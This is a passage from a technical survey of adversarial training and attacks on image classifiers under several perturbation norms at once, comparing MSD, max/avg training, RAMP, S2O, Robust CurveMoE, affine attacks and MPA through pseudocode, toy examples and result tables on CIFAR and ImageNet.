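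Recent experiments suggest that some of the measured loss comes from the training methods. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy on CIFAR-10 at two non-standard sets of radii after adding a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses among them according to the input. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for MSD, and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 35.84% for MSD. It also had higher clean accuracy and higher accuracy under each norm on both data sets, so the MSD networks had not reached the limit of joint training.

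## Choosing the strongest norm at each step

MSD, the baseline in the *Robust CurveMoE* comparison, searches for the worst perturbation of each image across all three norm balls. It compares the norms after every step, while the simplest method runs a full attack under each norm and compares the results at the end. Both methods produce a perturbation that lies inside at least one of the balls, so the attacker's limits stay the same.

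### Running the attacks separately

To measure union accuracy, a tester can run the existing ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks in turn on each image, skipping the remaining attacks once one succeeds.

The highest loss in the union of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls is the largest of the three balls' individual maximum losses. Three perfect attacks, one on each ball, would therefore find it, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. A method that mixes norms but stays inside the union can do better than separate attacks only because real attacks are imperfect.

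Tramèr and Boneh turned separate attacks into two ways of training a network:

- The "max" strategy attacks each training image under every norm and trains on the perturbation with the highest loss.
- The "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbations and minimises their average loss.

Suppose one network has losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5 on an image under the three attacks, and another has a loss of 0.6 under each. The first does better on the avg training objective because its average loss is lower, at 0.57, but it gives the correct class a probability of only 22% under the third attack. The second does better on the max training objective, and it classifies the image correctly under all three attacks because it gives the correct class a probability of 55% each time. Max training is therefore closer to what union accuracy measures.

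Training on the single worst perturbation also has some support in theory. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. The theorem assumes the attack has found the exact maximum, which PGD does not guarantee.

### How MSD works

Maini and colleagues object that each separate attack is short-sighted, because it ignores the extra room that the other balls provide. MSD (Multi Steepest Descent) instead keeps one perturbation and tries a step under every norm from it:

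```
δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    for each norm p in {1, 2, ∞}:
        v_p ← steepest ascent step of length α_p
        δ_p ← projection of δ + v_p onto the ℓp ball of radius ε_p
    δ ← the candidate δ_p with the highest loss
return δ
```

MSD chooses the norm separately for each image. Each iteration requires one gradient and three loss values, while running three separate attacks requires three gradients per step. This helps explain why an epoch of MSD took about a third less time than an epoch of max training in Croce and Hein's ResNet-18 experiments.

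In this example, ten black pixels start at 0, and the loss is linear, with a gradient of 4 for the first pixel and 1 for each of the other nine. The radii are 1 for ℓ1, 0.75 for ℓ2 and 0.5 for ℓ∞, and the step lengths, in the same order, are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The table shows each candidate after projection.

| Iteration | Norm | First pixel | Other nine pixels | Increase in loss from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
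| 1 | ℓ1 | 1 | 0 | **4** |
| 1 | ℓ2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 2 | ℓ1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | ℓ2 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 3.40 |
| 2 | ℓ∞ | 0.5 | 0.25 | **4.25** |

In the first iteration, MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate, which uses the whole ℓ1 budget on the first pixel. In the second, the ℓ1 step pushes that pixel to 2 and the projection brings it back to 1, so nothing changes. The ℓ∞ step moves the first pixel to 1.25 and the others to 0.25, and clipping then reduces the first to 0.5. This candidate still has the highest loss, so MSD switches to ℓ∞. A third iteration, again under ℓ∞, brings all ten pixels to 0.5. The total increase in loss is then 6.5, the most that any of the three balls allows.

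### What switching can gain and lose

After one iteration, MSD was already at the best point in the ℓ1 ball. An ℓ1 attack would have stayed there, while MSD switched norms and continued. But an ℓ∞ attack alone would have reached 6.5 in two iterations instead of three, so MSD had no advantage here over running the attacks separately.

MSD can have an advantage over the separate attacks when the loss curves. Suppose the loss dips as the first pixel brightens, so that at 0.25 this pixel adds only 0.5 and its gradient is negative, while nothing changes near 0 or from 0.4 upward. The ℓ∞ attack now moves the first pixel back and forth between 0 and 0.25, and its total never exceeds 5. MSD's first ℓ1 step takes the pixel past the dip. Clipping brings it back only to 0.5, which is still past the dip, and MSD goes on to reach a total of 6.5, higher than any of the separate attacks reaches.

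The greedy choice can also leave MSD stuck at a lower loss than a single-norm attack reaches. In the linear-loss example, if the ℓ∞ step is 0.2 instead of 0.25, the ℓ∞ candidate in the second iteration gains 2 + 9 × 0.2 = 3.8, less than the 4 that MSD already has from ℓ1. MSD keeps the ℓ1 candidate, which hasn't moved, so every later iteration is the same. MSD therefore stays at 4, while a separate ℓ∞ attack reaches 6.5 in three steps.

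The trap exists because a projection can undo most of the progress the attack made under another norm. With Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 radii, an ℓ1 attack may have changed a value by 0.2, and clipping to the ℓ∞ ball reduces that change to 0.03. Conversely, noise of 0.03 on all 3072 values has an ℓ1 norm of about 92, and projecting it onto the ℓ1 ball of radius 12 reduces each change to about 0.004. A switch therefore has to make up for a lot of lost progress in a single step, so the norm chosen in the first few iterations may well be chosen in the rest.

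Step lengths matter more in MSD than in separate attacks for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues used step lengths of 1.0 for ℓ1, 0.02 for ℓ2 and 0.003 for ℓ∞. If the loss is linear and there is no box constraint, the better of the textbook ℓ1 and ℓ∞ steps raises the loss by at least √(1.0 × 0.003) ≈ 0.055 times the gradient's ℓ2 norm, while the ℓ2 step raises it by 0.02 times that norm. Under these conditions, MSD can't choose the ℓ2 step in the first iteration.

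The pseudocode also returns the last perturbation, which may not be the best one, since MSD takes one of the three candidates even if all of them lower the loss. APGD avoids this by saving its best point.

### The results from 2020

Maini and colleagues trained networks with all three methods on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The radii for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ were 12, 0.5 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and 10, 2.0 and 0.3 on MNIST. They tested the networks on 1000 images, using the same 15 attacks as for their single-norm networks.

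| Data set | Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |
| MNIST | max | 98.6% | 51.0% | 61.9% | 52.6% | 42.1% |
| MNIST | avg | 99.1% | 65.2% | 60.1% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| MNIST | MSD | 98.3% | 62.7% | 67.9% | 65.0% | 58.4% |

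MSD led by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.3 on MNIST. The two older strategies ranked in opposite order on the two data sets, and Maini and colleagues took this as a sign that those strategies are unreliable.

The max network came last on CIFAR-10, which is odd because max training targets the union directly. Its weakness was against ℓ1 attacks. An ordinary ℓ1 PGD attack with more iterations and restarts reduced its accuracy to 39.5%, so the kind of attack used in its training could find these errors.

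On MNIST, part of the problem was gradient masking. The avg network kept 66.5% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD but only 45.4% under the gradient-free Pointwise Attack. For the MSD network, the two figures were almost equal, at 70.4% and 70.7%. Tramèr and Boneh had seen similar masking when they trained on all three norms at once, and they suggested training on gradient-free attacks, which take a lot of computation. MSD uses gradients too, but Maini and colleagues found that its network had fewer of the threshold filters that hide useful gradients.

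The comparison was slightly uneven because the older methods, max and avg, used different training settings, which were meant to help them. Their networks trained with an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 instead of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and an ℓ1 radius of 12 instead of 10 on MNIST. Training of the max network on MNIST also stopped after four epochs, because further training biased it towards ℓ∞.

Maini and colleagues also measured how much tuning each method needed. They trained MNIST networks with 24 combinations of step lengths and tested each network with three PGD attacks and the Pointwise Attack. About 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50% union accuracy. Only 10% of the max runs exceeded 40%, and avg was more sensitive than max. Nearly all the networks exceeded 50% when tested with only the gradient attacks, so someone who tuned max or avg without a gradient-free attack could easily have chosen a bad network.

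They add that shortening or lengthening the step for one norm corrects an MSD network that favours another, but that the same adjustment does not help max or avg. The ten-pixel example shows why this affects MSD, where step length determines which norm is chosen. It also suggests that a poor setting could do harm, but in these runs MSD was the least sensitive of the three methods to a poor setting.

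A second comparison used networks that Tramèr and Boneh had trained, with their radii and approximately their attacks. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ only, union accuracy was 59.4% for avg, 61.1% for max and 63.2% for MSD. MSD's lead of 2.1 points over max is much smaller than in the main experiment, and here max did better than avg. On MNIST, MSD scored 65.2% and max 52.4%. The same MSD network scored 58.4% in the main test, which used more attacks and ten restarts, so the evaluation alone can change the result by nearly seven points.

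### Stronger tests and retrained baselines

Croce and Hein later retested the published 2020 networks. On MNIST, at the same radii, union accuracy fell to 48.7% for MSD, 21.1% for avg and 20.3% for max, and MSD's lead over the other two grew. However, SAT, which picks one norm at random for each batch, averaged 53.9% in the same table, so training could beat the 2020 MSD network without comparing the norms on every image.

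On CIFAR-10, the published MSD network fell from 47.0% to 41.4%. A small part of this drop may come from the ℓ∞ radius, which was 8/255 (about 0.0314) instead of 0.03.

They also trained new CIFAR-10 networks with each method. The table gives averages over five runs for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and evaluated with AutoAttack at the standard radii.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
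|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4 ± 0.7% |
| avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1 ± 0.8% |
| max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0 ± 0.7% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9 ± 0.8% |

The 12-point gap between MSD and max has disappeared. Both are about 4 points ahead of avg, as expected of methods that target the worst case. In another pair of runs, on a network whose epochs took more than five times as long, max scored 47.4% and avg 45.1%.

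The most likely explanation is that the 2020 max network trained on a weak ℓ1 attack. It kept 39.4% accuracy under the ℓ1 attacks of the time, while the retrained network keeps 48.6% under much stronger ones. If each separate attack comes close to the worst perturbation in its own ball, MSD can find little that they miss, and its remaining advantage is speed.

### Better for training than for testing

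Maini and colleagues used MSD to train networks, but they did not use it as an attack to measure the finished networks' accuracy. The 15 attacks in their tables are all other methods, and they encourage others to test with many attacks and restarts. The work on Robust CurveMoE also uses MSD for training, and tests with AutoAttack under each norm.

A single MSD run produces one perturbation per image, so if an early choice leads to the wrong ball, the attack fails on that image. Separate attacks make at least one full attempt in each ball, and only one has to succeed. A miss matters less in training, because MSD attacks every training image once per epoch for 50 epochs while the network keeps changing, so it has many chances to find a weakness it missed before.

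Testing an MSD-trained network with MSD would also miss any kinds of adversarial examples that MSD missed during training. The drop from 47.0% to 41.4% shows that such a network can have errors that even a broad set of 2020 attacks did not find.

This evidence is indirect. It shows how researchers use MSD and why testing with MSD alone would be risky. A proper comparison would give MSD and three separate attacks the same number of gradient computations on the same networks. Even if MSD is weaker on its own, it could be worth adding to an ensemble because it might break some images that the separate attacks miss, as in the example with the dip.

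### RAMP

*RAMP* returns to separate attacks but adds a term to the training loss. It starts from the observation that one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 perturbations destroys much of an ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ∞ robustness. To limit this, it works as follows at the standard radii:

1. Attack each image with APGD under ℓ1 and, separately, under ℓ∞.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on whichever of the two perturbations has the higher loss, as in max training.
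3. Find the images that the network still classifies correctly under ℓ∞.
4. For those images, add a penalty when the predicted probabilities under ℓ1 differ from those under ℓ∞.

A weight λ controls the size of the penalty, which is meant to make images that survive the ℓ∞ attack also survive the ℓ1 attack, as union accuracy requires. At other radii, the method may select a different pair of norms.

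RAMP also uses ordinary training on clean images. In each epoch it computes a clean update to the weights from clean images and an adversarial update from perturbed images, then compares their directions layer by layer. If the two point in broadly the same direction, it scales the clean update in proportion to their similarity. Otherwise it discards the clean update for that layer. The final change to the weights is the average of the adversarial update and what remains of the clean one.

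With the same ResNet-18 design, radii and test as in the table above, RAMP reached 44.6 ± 0.6% union accuracy with λ = 5 and 44.0 ± 0.2% with λ = 2. The higher figure is 0.6 points above max and 0.7 above MSD, which is within the variation between runs. The RAMP paper took its baselines from Croce and Hein without retraining them, so the difference is even harder to interpret. RAMP needs two attacks per image where max needs three, so it may still be preferable for its speed.

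Its lead over max is clearer at two other sets of radii, though only in training from scratch.

| Radii (ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞) | Training | E-AT | max | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | From scratch | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | From scratch | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | Fine-tuning | 31.5% | 36.6% | 36.9% |

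With fine-tuning, max is within 0.3 points of RAMP. On larger networks, the paper compares RAMP only with E-AT, which it beats by 1.7 to 4.8 points on five CIFAR-10 networks and by 3.1 and 5.7 points on two ImageNet networks. Those results don't show whether RAMP would also beat max or MSD on these networks.

Training on several norms seems to help against other kinds of perturbation too. The paper tested WideResNet-28-10 networks on six kinds they had not trained on, including fog, snow and elastic distortion. The share of images classified correctly under all six was 26.1% for RAMP, 24.4% for max and 21.9% for E-AT. The best single-norm network, trained on ℓ∞, reached 19.1%.

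### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Generalist++* (2025) includes MSD, E-AT and RAMP among its baselines, but it defines "union" as the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy under AutoAttack. For Croce and Hein's E-AT network, that definition would give (42.7% + 67.5%)/2 = 55.1%, although only 42.4% of images withstand attacks in all three norms. Its union figures therefore can't be compared with the others.

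*S2O*, published in March 2026, adds a second penalty to RAMP. The penalty reduces correlations between the network's weights, which the method estimates from the last layer's activations. It adds about 20% to the time per epoch in ordinary adversarial training. With training from scratch, union accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.1% to 59.9% at the first set of radii in the table above, and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the second.

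These gains are about the size of the run-to-run variation that RAMP reported at the standard radii, and the table gives no measure of variation for S2O. It also omits MSD and results at the standard radii. The result is the highest in the comparison, but it is weak evidence of a better method.

Robust CurveMoE, from August 2026, uses MSD as a component as well as a baseline. It trains one network on ℓ1 and another on ℓ∞, then looks for a curve of networks between their two sets of weights:

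(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂, for t from 0 to 1

The method keeps the endpoints θ₁ and θ₂ fixed and trains ω, which sets the shape of the curve, on MSD perturbations. It then picks four points on the curve, the best one for clean images and the best one for each of the three norms, and copies three layers from each into a combined network as "experts". In each of these layers, a small router chooses one expert for each input. A final round of training uses MSD again.

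The comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, used WideResNet-28-10 networks, attacked with AutoAttack at the standard radii. ERMC, the other baseline, picks a single network from a similar curve.

| Method | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 54.72% | 24.85% | 33.16% | 17.63% | 15.21% |
| ERMC | 55.65% | 17.42% | 35.90% | 18.32% | 15.86% |
| Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 28.40% | 36.48% | 19.71% | 18.23% |

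Robust CurveMoE leads MSD by 3 points, but its network is larger because it stores four versions of three layers. It also requires training two endpoints for 150 epochs each, plus 100 more epochs for the curve and the experts.

A more serious problem appears in the paper's own tests, which include an ℓ∞ attack designed to push the router toward the ℓ1 expert while making that expert fail. On CIFAR-100, this attack left 14.58% accuracy, compared with 19.71% under AutoAttack. If it used the standard radius and the same test images, the true union accuracy is also at most 14.58%, below the 15.21% measured for MSD.

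On ImageNet-100, accuracy under the same attack was 38.18%, still above MSD's union accuracy of 35.84%. A looser rule for choosing experts raised ℓ∞ accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.96% to 47.53% on that data set, but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack to 15.67%. AutoAttack was not designed to exploit a router, so the union accuracy it gives for networks of this kind can be far too high.

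## Mixing norms within one perturbation

MSD and the separate attacks always end inside one of the three balls. Other attacks combine changes limited by different norms in a single perturbation, such as a few large specks on top of faint noise. The result can lie outside all three balls. How much an attacker gains depends heavily on whether the two kinds of change share one budget or each get a full one.

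### The affine attack

Tramèr and Boneh proposed an attack that shares the budget. It gives a fraction β of the first budget to one norm and 1 − β of the second budget to the other. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the perturbation is

δ = r₁ + r₂, with ‖r₁‖₁ ≤ βε₁ and ‖r₂‖∞ ≤ (1 − β)ε∞

The attacker picks β between 0 and 1 separately for each image. With an ℓ1 radius of 12 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, β = ½ allows 6 units of ℓ1 change plus noise of up to 4/255 on every value. Over all choices of β, these perturbations fill the convex hull of the two balls.

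Against a linear classifier, this sharing gains nothing. Let w be the classifier's weights, and let M be the largest change in its score that either ball allows. Write r₁ = βa and r₂ = (1 − β)b, where a lies in the full ℓ1 ball and b in the full ℓ∞ ball. Then

w·δ = β(w·a) + (1 − β)(w·b) ≤ βM + (1 − β)M = M

The attacker can already reach M by using only one norm (β = 0 or β = 1). The balls are symmetric, so the same limit applies whether the attacker wants to raise or lower the score.

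An affine attack can substantially raise a nonlinear classifier's error rate. In the toy problem with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, a nonlinear classifier had an error rate of about 33% against separate ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks with radii of 3 and 0.03. Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier has an error rate of at least 50% against the affine attack at those radii. With β = 1/3, the attacker can remove all information about the label by using the same weighted average that defeats every linear classifier in this setting.

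### The affine attack on trained networks

Tramèr and Boneh also ran affine attacks on networks they had trained with the max strategy. For ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the attack updates the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ parts of the perturbation in turn. To combine ℓ∞ noise with small rotations and shifts of the image, the attack tries random rotations and shifts within their share of the budget, adds ℓ∞ noise to each, and keeps the result that is worst for the network.

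| Data set | Perturbations | Accuracy against separate attacks | Accuracy against the affine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 and ℓ∞ | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ and rotation | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ and rotation | 83.8% | 62.6% |

They read the first row as agreeing with the linear theory, in which mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ adds nothing. The drop of 3.1 points is 31 images out of 1000. Curved decision boundaries could explain it, but so could the extra attack run, since another run often breaks a few more images. They did not test ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together on MNIST because of gradient masking.

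Rotations behave differently because reducing the rotation budget may not reduce the effect proportionally. In the toy problem, a rotation moves the strong feature to one of 49 positions. If the nearest position is also the most damaging, the attacker needs only 2/49 of the rotation budget and keeps 96% of the ℓ∞ radius. If each attack alone lowers the score by 1 and an error requires a drop of 1.1, neither attack causes an error alone, but together they lower the score by 1.96. This can happen even with a linear classifier.

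### How MPA chooses a norm for each pixel

Tran and colleagues present their Multiple Perturbation Attack (MPA) as a refinement of MSD, which chooses one norm for the whole image at each step. MPA chooses a norm for each "pixel", which here means each of the 3072 colour values, and does not share the budget between norms. Tran and colleagues say MSD is too weak to use as an attack on trained networks, but their tables include no results for MSD.

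Three choices for each of 3072 values give about 10^1466 combinations, too many to try. MPA instead learns a coefficient c for each value i and norm p, and turns the coefficients into weights with a softmax:

wᵢₚ = exp(cᵢₚ/τ) / (exp(cᵢ₁/τ) + exp(cᵢ₂/τ) + exp(cᵢ∞/τ))

The three weights for a value add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how much of that total goes to the largest coefficient. For coefficients of 0.03, 0.01 and 0, the weights are about 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at τ = 1, but 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at τ = 0.01. A low temperature therefore comes close to choosing one norm while keeping the choice smooth enough for gradient ascent.

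The full attack runs as follows:

```
δ ← 0
c ← random numbers
repeat up to 20 times:
    g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
    v_1, v_2, v_∞ ← steepest ascent steps for g
    repeat 17 times:
        w ← softmax of c at temperature 0.01
        m ← weighted sum of v_1, v_2 and v_∞ at each value
        c ← c + 0.001 × gradient of the loss at x + δ + m with respect to c
    for each norm p in {1, 2, ∞}:
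        S_p ← the values whose largest coefficient is for p
        δ on S_p ← projection of δ + v_p on S_p onto the ℓp ball of radius ε_p
    stop if the network misclassifies x + δ
return δ
```

The coefficients carry over from one iteration to the next, and Tran and colleagues found that this made the attack considerably stronger. For ℓ1, they use the version of the step that spreads the change over several values.

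The inner loop compares the three steps before any projection, so it does not account for how much of each budget a step uses. The nonzero values in each step have the same sign as the gradient, so if the loss is linear, the loop favours whichever step is longest at each value.

The paper uses step lengths of 0.05 for ℓ2 and 0.003 for ℓ∞, so the ℓ2 step is longer only where the gradient is at least 3.3 times its root-mean-square size. Most values therefore get small ℓ∞ changes, and those with the strongest gradients get larger ℓ1 or ℓ2 changes.

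### Robust accuracy under MPA

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Tran and colleagues attacked the first 1000 test images with radii of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 0.03 for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, they used 5000 images and halved the radii. The table gives robust accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. "Best PGD" is the lowest of the three single-norm PGD results, and AA is AutoAttack. Every network except the two MSD ones was trained for ℓ∞ robustness.

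| Data set | Network | Clean | Best PGD | AA, ℓ1 | AA, ℓ2 | AA, ℓ∞ | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi, 2021 | 92.9% | 41.2% | 10.7% | 68.8% | 67.3% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal, 2021 | 89.5% | 39.8% | 8.6% | 64.1% | 67.6% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gowal, 2020 | 90.7% | 39.9% | 7.1% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 20.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | MSD | 83.5% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 65.9% | 44.1% | 26.0% |
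| CIFAR-100 | Gowal, 2020 | 69.3% | 16.7% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 35.7% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Debenedetti, 2022 | 70.1% | 27.8% | 11.9% | 46.0% | 35.1% | 14.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Rebuffi, 2021 | 62.3% | 20.3% | 7.3% | 39.1% | 34.3% | 10.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | MSD | 56.6% | 25.8% | 27.4% | 39.0% | 22.2% | 14.0% |
| ImageNet | Debenedetti, 2022 | 80.0% | 69.0% | 71.3% | 77.4% | 55.4% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet | Salman, 2020 | 74.8% | 62.7% | 50.6% | 69.7% | 47.0% | 39.4% |
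| ImageNet | Engstrom, 2019 | 70.0% | 55.9% | 44.4% | 65.0% | 37.9% | 31.7% |

MPA's largest lead is on the MSD network for CIFAR-10, where it leaves 26.0% accuracy, 18.1 points less than ℓ∞ AutoAttack leaves. (ℓ1 AutoAttack is the runner-up in the paper's text, but ℓ∞ AutoAttack is second in its table.) On the six ℓ∞-trained CIFAR networks, ℓ1 AutoAttack is stronger than MPA, by 10 to 14 points on CIFAR-10 and 2 to 5 on CIFAR-100.

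On ImageNet, MPA leads by 2 to 8 points. But the ℓ1 budget there is only 6, compared with 40 or 255 in other work, so this is a weak test of ℓ1 attacks.

MPA also beats PGD under every norm on all 11 networks, which Tran and colleagues take as a sign that it picks the right norm for each pixel. But over a full run, MPA can compute 360 gradients (18 per iteration), while PGD computes 20. Tran and colleagues also chose MPA's temperature and number of inner steps by testing on the MSD defence, where MPA's lead was largest.

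The ℓ1 version of PGD is a doubtful baseline too. Its step length is given as 0.05, so 20 steps from the original image could use at most 1 unit of the ℓ1 budget of 12. But its reported visibility implies a Euclidean length of about 1.5, which is impossible if the ℓ1 norm is at most 1. Either the printed step length is wrong or the attack started somewhere else. AutoAttack is the more reliable comparison, and according to an appendix, it ran in its standard version.

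### A full budget for every group

The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a member of one and a member of the other. For the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls, it is

{a + b : ‖a‖₁ ≤ ε₁ and ‖b‖∞ ≤ ε∞}

The affine attack scales a and b down so that their shares of the budgets add up to 1. MPA instead splits the image into three groups of values and perturbs each group by up to the full radius of its own norm, so the total perturbation lies in the Minkowski sum of the three balls. The perturbation cannot reach every point of that sum, because the groups do not overlap, but it can lie far outside the balls and their convex hull.

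Suppose the loss is linear, with a gradient of 1 for 12 of the input values and 0.13 for the other 3060. The radii are 12 for ℓ1 and 0.03 for ℓ∞, and each of the 12 values with gradient 1 has room to increase by 1.

| Perturbation | Gain | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1: the 12 strong values move by 1 | 12.00 | 12.0 | 3.46 | 1 |
| ℓ∞: all 3072 values move by 0.03 | 12.29 | 92.2 | 1.66 | 0.03 |
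| Mixed: the 12 move by 1, the rest by 0.03 | 23.93 | 103.8 | 3.84 | 1 |
| Mixed, with every change halved | 11.97 | 51.9 | 1.92 | 0.5 |

The mixed perturbation gains almost twice as much as either single-norm attack. But its ℓ1 norm is more than eight times the ℓ1 radius, and its ℓ∞ norm is 33 times the ℓ∞ radius. It also lies far outside the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5, where the best gain is only about 4.

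Halving every change in the mixed perturbation makes it an affine perturbation with β = ½, and the advantage disappears. An ordinary ℓ∞ attack could match the full mixed gain with a radius of 0.058, slightly less than double the original radius.

A classifier that errs only when the loss rises by 13 would therefore withstand the ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and affine attacks, but not the mixed one. The single-norm attacks would fail even though each found the best point in its ball.

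It is unclear how often MPA's actual perturbations leave all three balls, because Tran and colleagues do not report the perturbations' norms. They argue that a single norm for the whole image does not suit an attack that uses several. Their PSNR figure for the MSD network implies a typical ℓ2 norm of 1.3, well over twice the ℓ2 radius. A perturbation also leaves the ℓ1 ball if its average change exceeds 0.004, and the ℓ∞ ball if any value changes by more than 0.03.

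### Better search or a larger budget

One way to separate the two explanations is to run MPA with a shared budget. Let δ₁, δ₂ and δ∞ be the parts of the perturbation in the three groups. The attacker would have to satisfy

‖δ₁‖₁/ε₁ + ‖δ₂‖₂/ε₂ + ‖δ∞‖∞/ε∞ ≤ 1

This rule keeps the perturbation inside the convex hull of the three balls. If MPA kept most of its lead, its search or the network's curvature would have to be the cause. The closest existing result, the 3.1-point drop under the affine attack, suggests a small benefit, but it comes from a different network and smaller radii.

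MPA's results should also be compared with union accuracy, but the paper gives only single-norm accuracies. For the MSD network on CIFAR-10, the lowest of these under AutoAttack is 44.1%, so union accuracy can't be higher than that. In Croce and Hein's tests of networks trained with MSD, union accuracy was 1.0 and 2.3 points below the lowest single-norm accuracy. A similar difference here would leave MPA ahead by more than 15 points, so the missing union figure probably doesn't explain its lead.

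Results on the ℓ∞-trained networks show that MPA's search is not generally better. MPA can assign every value to ℓ1, so its allowed set contains the whole ℓ1 ball. Yet on the three CIFAR-10 networks, ℓ1 AutoAttack left accuracy 10.0 to 13.6 points lower than MPA did. MPA therefore missed a successful perturbation within its limits on at least that share of the images. On the MSD network, MPA's lead is more likely due to its extra budget than to a better search.

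A simpler version of MPA that chose a norm at random for each value, and projected the groups in the same way, could show whether the learned weights matter. Tran and colleagues found that more inner steps helped up to a point, but they acknowledge that they set the learning rate arbitrarily and have no theory to support the combination.

### Combining norms to shrink the budget

An attack can also combine norms by limiting the perturbation in two norms at once. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) added a cap on each value's change to ordinary ℓ1 attacks, so the allowed set is the intersection of an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball. After every step, the attacks project exactly onto this set, using the same soft-thresholding as ℓ1-APGD with the cap as an additional limit on how far each value can change.

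On normally trained networks, the cap made little difference. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and data set tested, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under a cap of 32/255 or less. The ℓ1 budgets were 4 on CIFAR and 20 on ImageNet. With a cap of 16/255, APGD's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%.

The attack has to enforce the cap during its search. On 4750 CIFAR-10 images, clipping APGD's finished perturbations to 16/255 reduced its success rate to 46.7%, while projecting at every step gave 92.2%. Clipping at the end discards part of the perturbation, but an attack that enforces the cap throughout can use that part of the budget to change other values.

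The effect of a cap varied more among networks trained for robustness. With an ℓ1 budget of 4, APGD succeeded on 12.1% of images on an MSD network, and adding a cap of 64/255 lowered this to 12.0%. On two ℓ∞-trained vision transformers, every cap tested reduced the number of successful APGD attacks by more than 5%. Large changes seem to matter more for attacking those networks, which fits their usual weakness to ℓ1 attacks.

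These experiments separate the effect of the search from the effect of the budget more clearly than the MPA comparison does. A cap shrinks the set of allowed perturbations and can't add successful ones, so any rise in success must come from the search. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD's success rate rose from 63.5% without a cap to 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. On a ResNet-50, APGD with a looser cap led the uncapped version by 4 points after one run, but by only 2 points after five. Adding a second norm can therefore make the search easier, even though it leaves the attacker fewer options.

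Shirian and colleagues also matched the budgets image by image. They measured the ℓ1 norm of each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack with that norm as its radius. A similar test would suit MPA. It would measure the norms of each finished perturbation and use them as the radii for the single-norm attacks.

### The argument from visibility

Tran and colleagues defend MPA by arguing that a good adversarial example has to fool the model and look identical to the original. They treat a norm as only a stand-in for the second requirement, so a perturbation may leave the norm balls if the image still looks clean. This is reasonable, because norms are poor predictors of what people notice.

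It does mean the comparison should keep visibility equal instead of the radii. The paper's visibility averages don't do this, because each covers only the images that the attack broke, and MPA stops at its first success. Easy images may therefore improve MPA's average by needing very little change, while the harder images that produce its lead may need much more.

A fairer test would let a single-norm attack stop early too, and raise its radius until its perturbations were as visible as MPA's. That attack might do as much damage as MPA. In *RAMP*, an ordinary ℓ2 attack with a radius of 1.5 reduced an E-AT network's accuracy to 25.5%, almost the same as the MSD network's accuracy under MPA. The networks differ, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it shows that a larger budget under one norm can have an effect of this size.

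### Later attacks that combine norms

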